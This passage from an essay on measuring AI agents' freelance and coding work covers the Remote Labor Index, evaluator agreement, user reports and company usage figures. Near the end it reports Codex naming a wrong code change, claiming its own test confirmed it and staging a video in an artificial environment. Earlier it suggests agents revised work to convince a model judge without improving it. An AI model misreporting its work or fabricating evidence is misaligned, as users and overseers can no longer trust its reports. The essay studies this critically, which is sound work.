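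The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's errors to models still being bad at using professional software. The critic could be another cause. The newer agents had revised their work to satisfy the critic, and because the critic and the judge are both models, the revisions may have made the work more convincing to the judge without improving it as much for a client.

Human evaluation has weaknesses too. Three people evaluate each project and the majority decides. Their reported agreement is 94.4%, but because almost every project fails, evaluators would often agree by chance. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. The evaluators also know which version came from the agent, which could make them stricter or more lenient. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info", which Epoch uses when it can't reach a verdict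 on a benchmark's quality.

### Longer projects are not harder here

METR's software tasks get harder for agents the longer they take a human. But on the Remote Labor Index, agents' success stayed level or rose slightly with human time. The models could not yet do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. They did finish some coding and digital art jobs in minutes, though these would take a person hours.

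This shows that a time horizon measured on software can't predict success across freelance work in general. It doesn't show that errors stop compounding in real work. The projects differ so much that the kind of work may matter more than its length, and 15 or 20 successes are too few to show a clear trend for a model. Comparing short and long projects within a single field, such as data analysis, would be a better test.

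The overall automation rate is also a poor estimate of how well agents analyse data. Many projects require video, sound or 3D models, and an agent can fail them for reasons that hardly matter in a spreadsheet. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the early agents' failures it analysed, and incomplete work, such as missing files or videos that ended too soon, in 35.7%. Report writing and data retrieval were among the few areas where early agents sometimes succeeded. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so it doesn't test whether an agent would ask what "sales" meant.

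### What users and companies report

People who choose their own tasks often rate agents much more favourably. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra, the model that failed all of Epoch's tasks in October. Its writers used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks and concluded that the model belongs to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

Both accounts could be accurate. Engineers can give a model work that suits it and correct it along the way, while Epoch allowed one attempt without help. Much of the engineers' work is also code, and running a program reveals many of its mistakes.

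In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) set an even more favourable test by asking Fable 5.2 to create the most impressive thing it could for a blog post. Mollick judged the resulting video to be about as good as a human expert's. Because the model chose its own task, the result shows what it can do at its best, but little about how it would handle an assignment. Mollick also found important gaps in its abilities, but says they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. This agrees with Epoch's finding that the remaining problems are largely ones of judgement.

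Company figures show how much people use agents, but they are weak evidence of the quality of the work. *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that its coding agents now do 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. This ratio measures effort rather than useful output, so it could be the same for an engineer who kept all of the agents' work and one who threw away two thirds of it. OpenAI also sells these agents, and its engineers probably know better than most users which tasks to give them.

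In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, danluu describes using Codex in mid-2025 to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex first named a change made outside the dates danluu had specified. After one or two more wrong answers, it named a plausible change and reported that its own test had confirmed it. It also produced a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed afterwards. When danluu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, it turned out that Codex had staged the video in an artificial environment.

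The next change Codex named was the right one, and danluu still considered the exercise a huge time saver. But a person had to reject each wrong answer, including one that the agent's own test supported. danluu could do this by checking dates and running the program. To check a total of £438, the shop's owner would have to go back to the orders and work out which ones count as sales.
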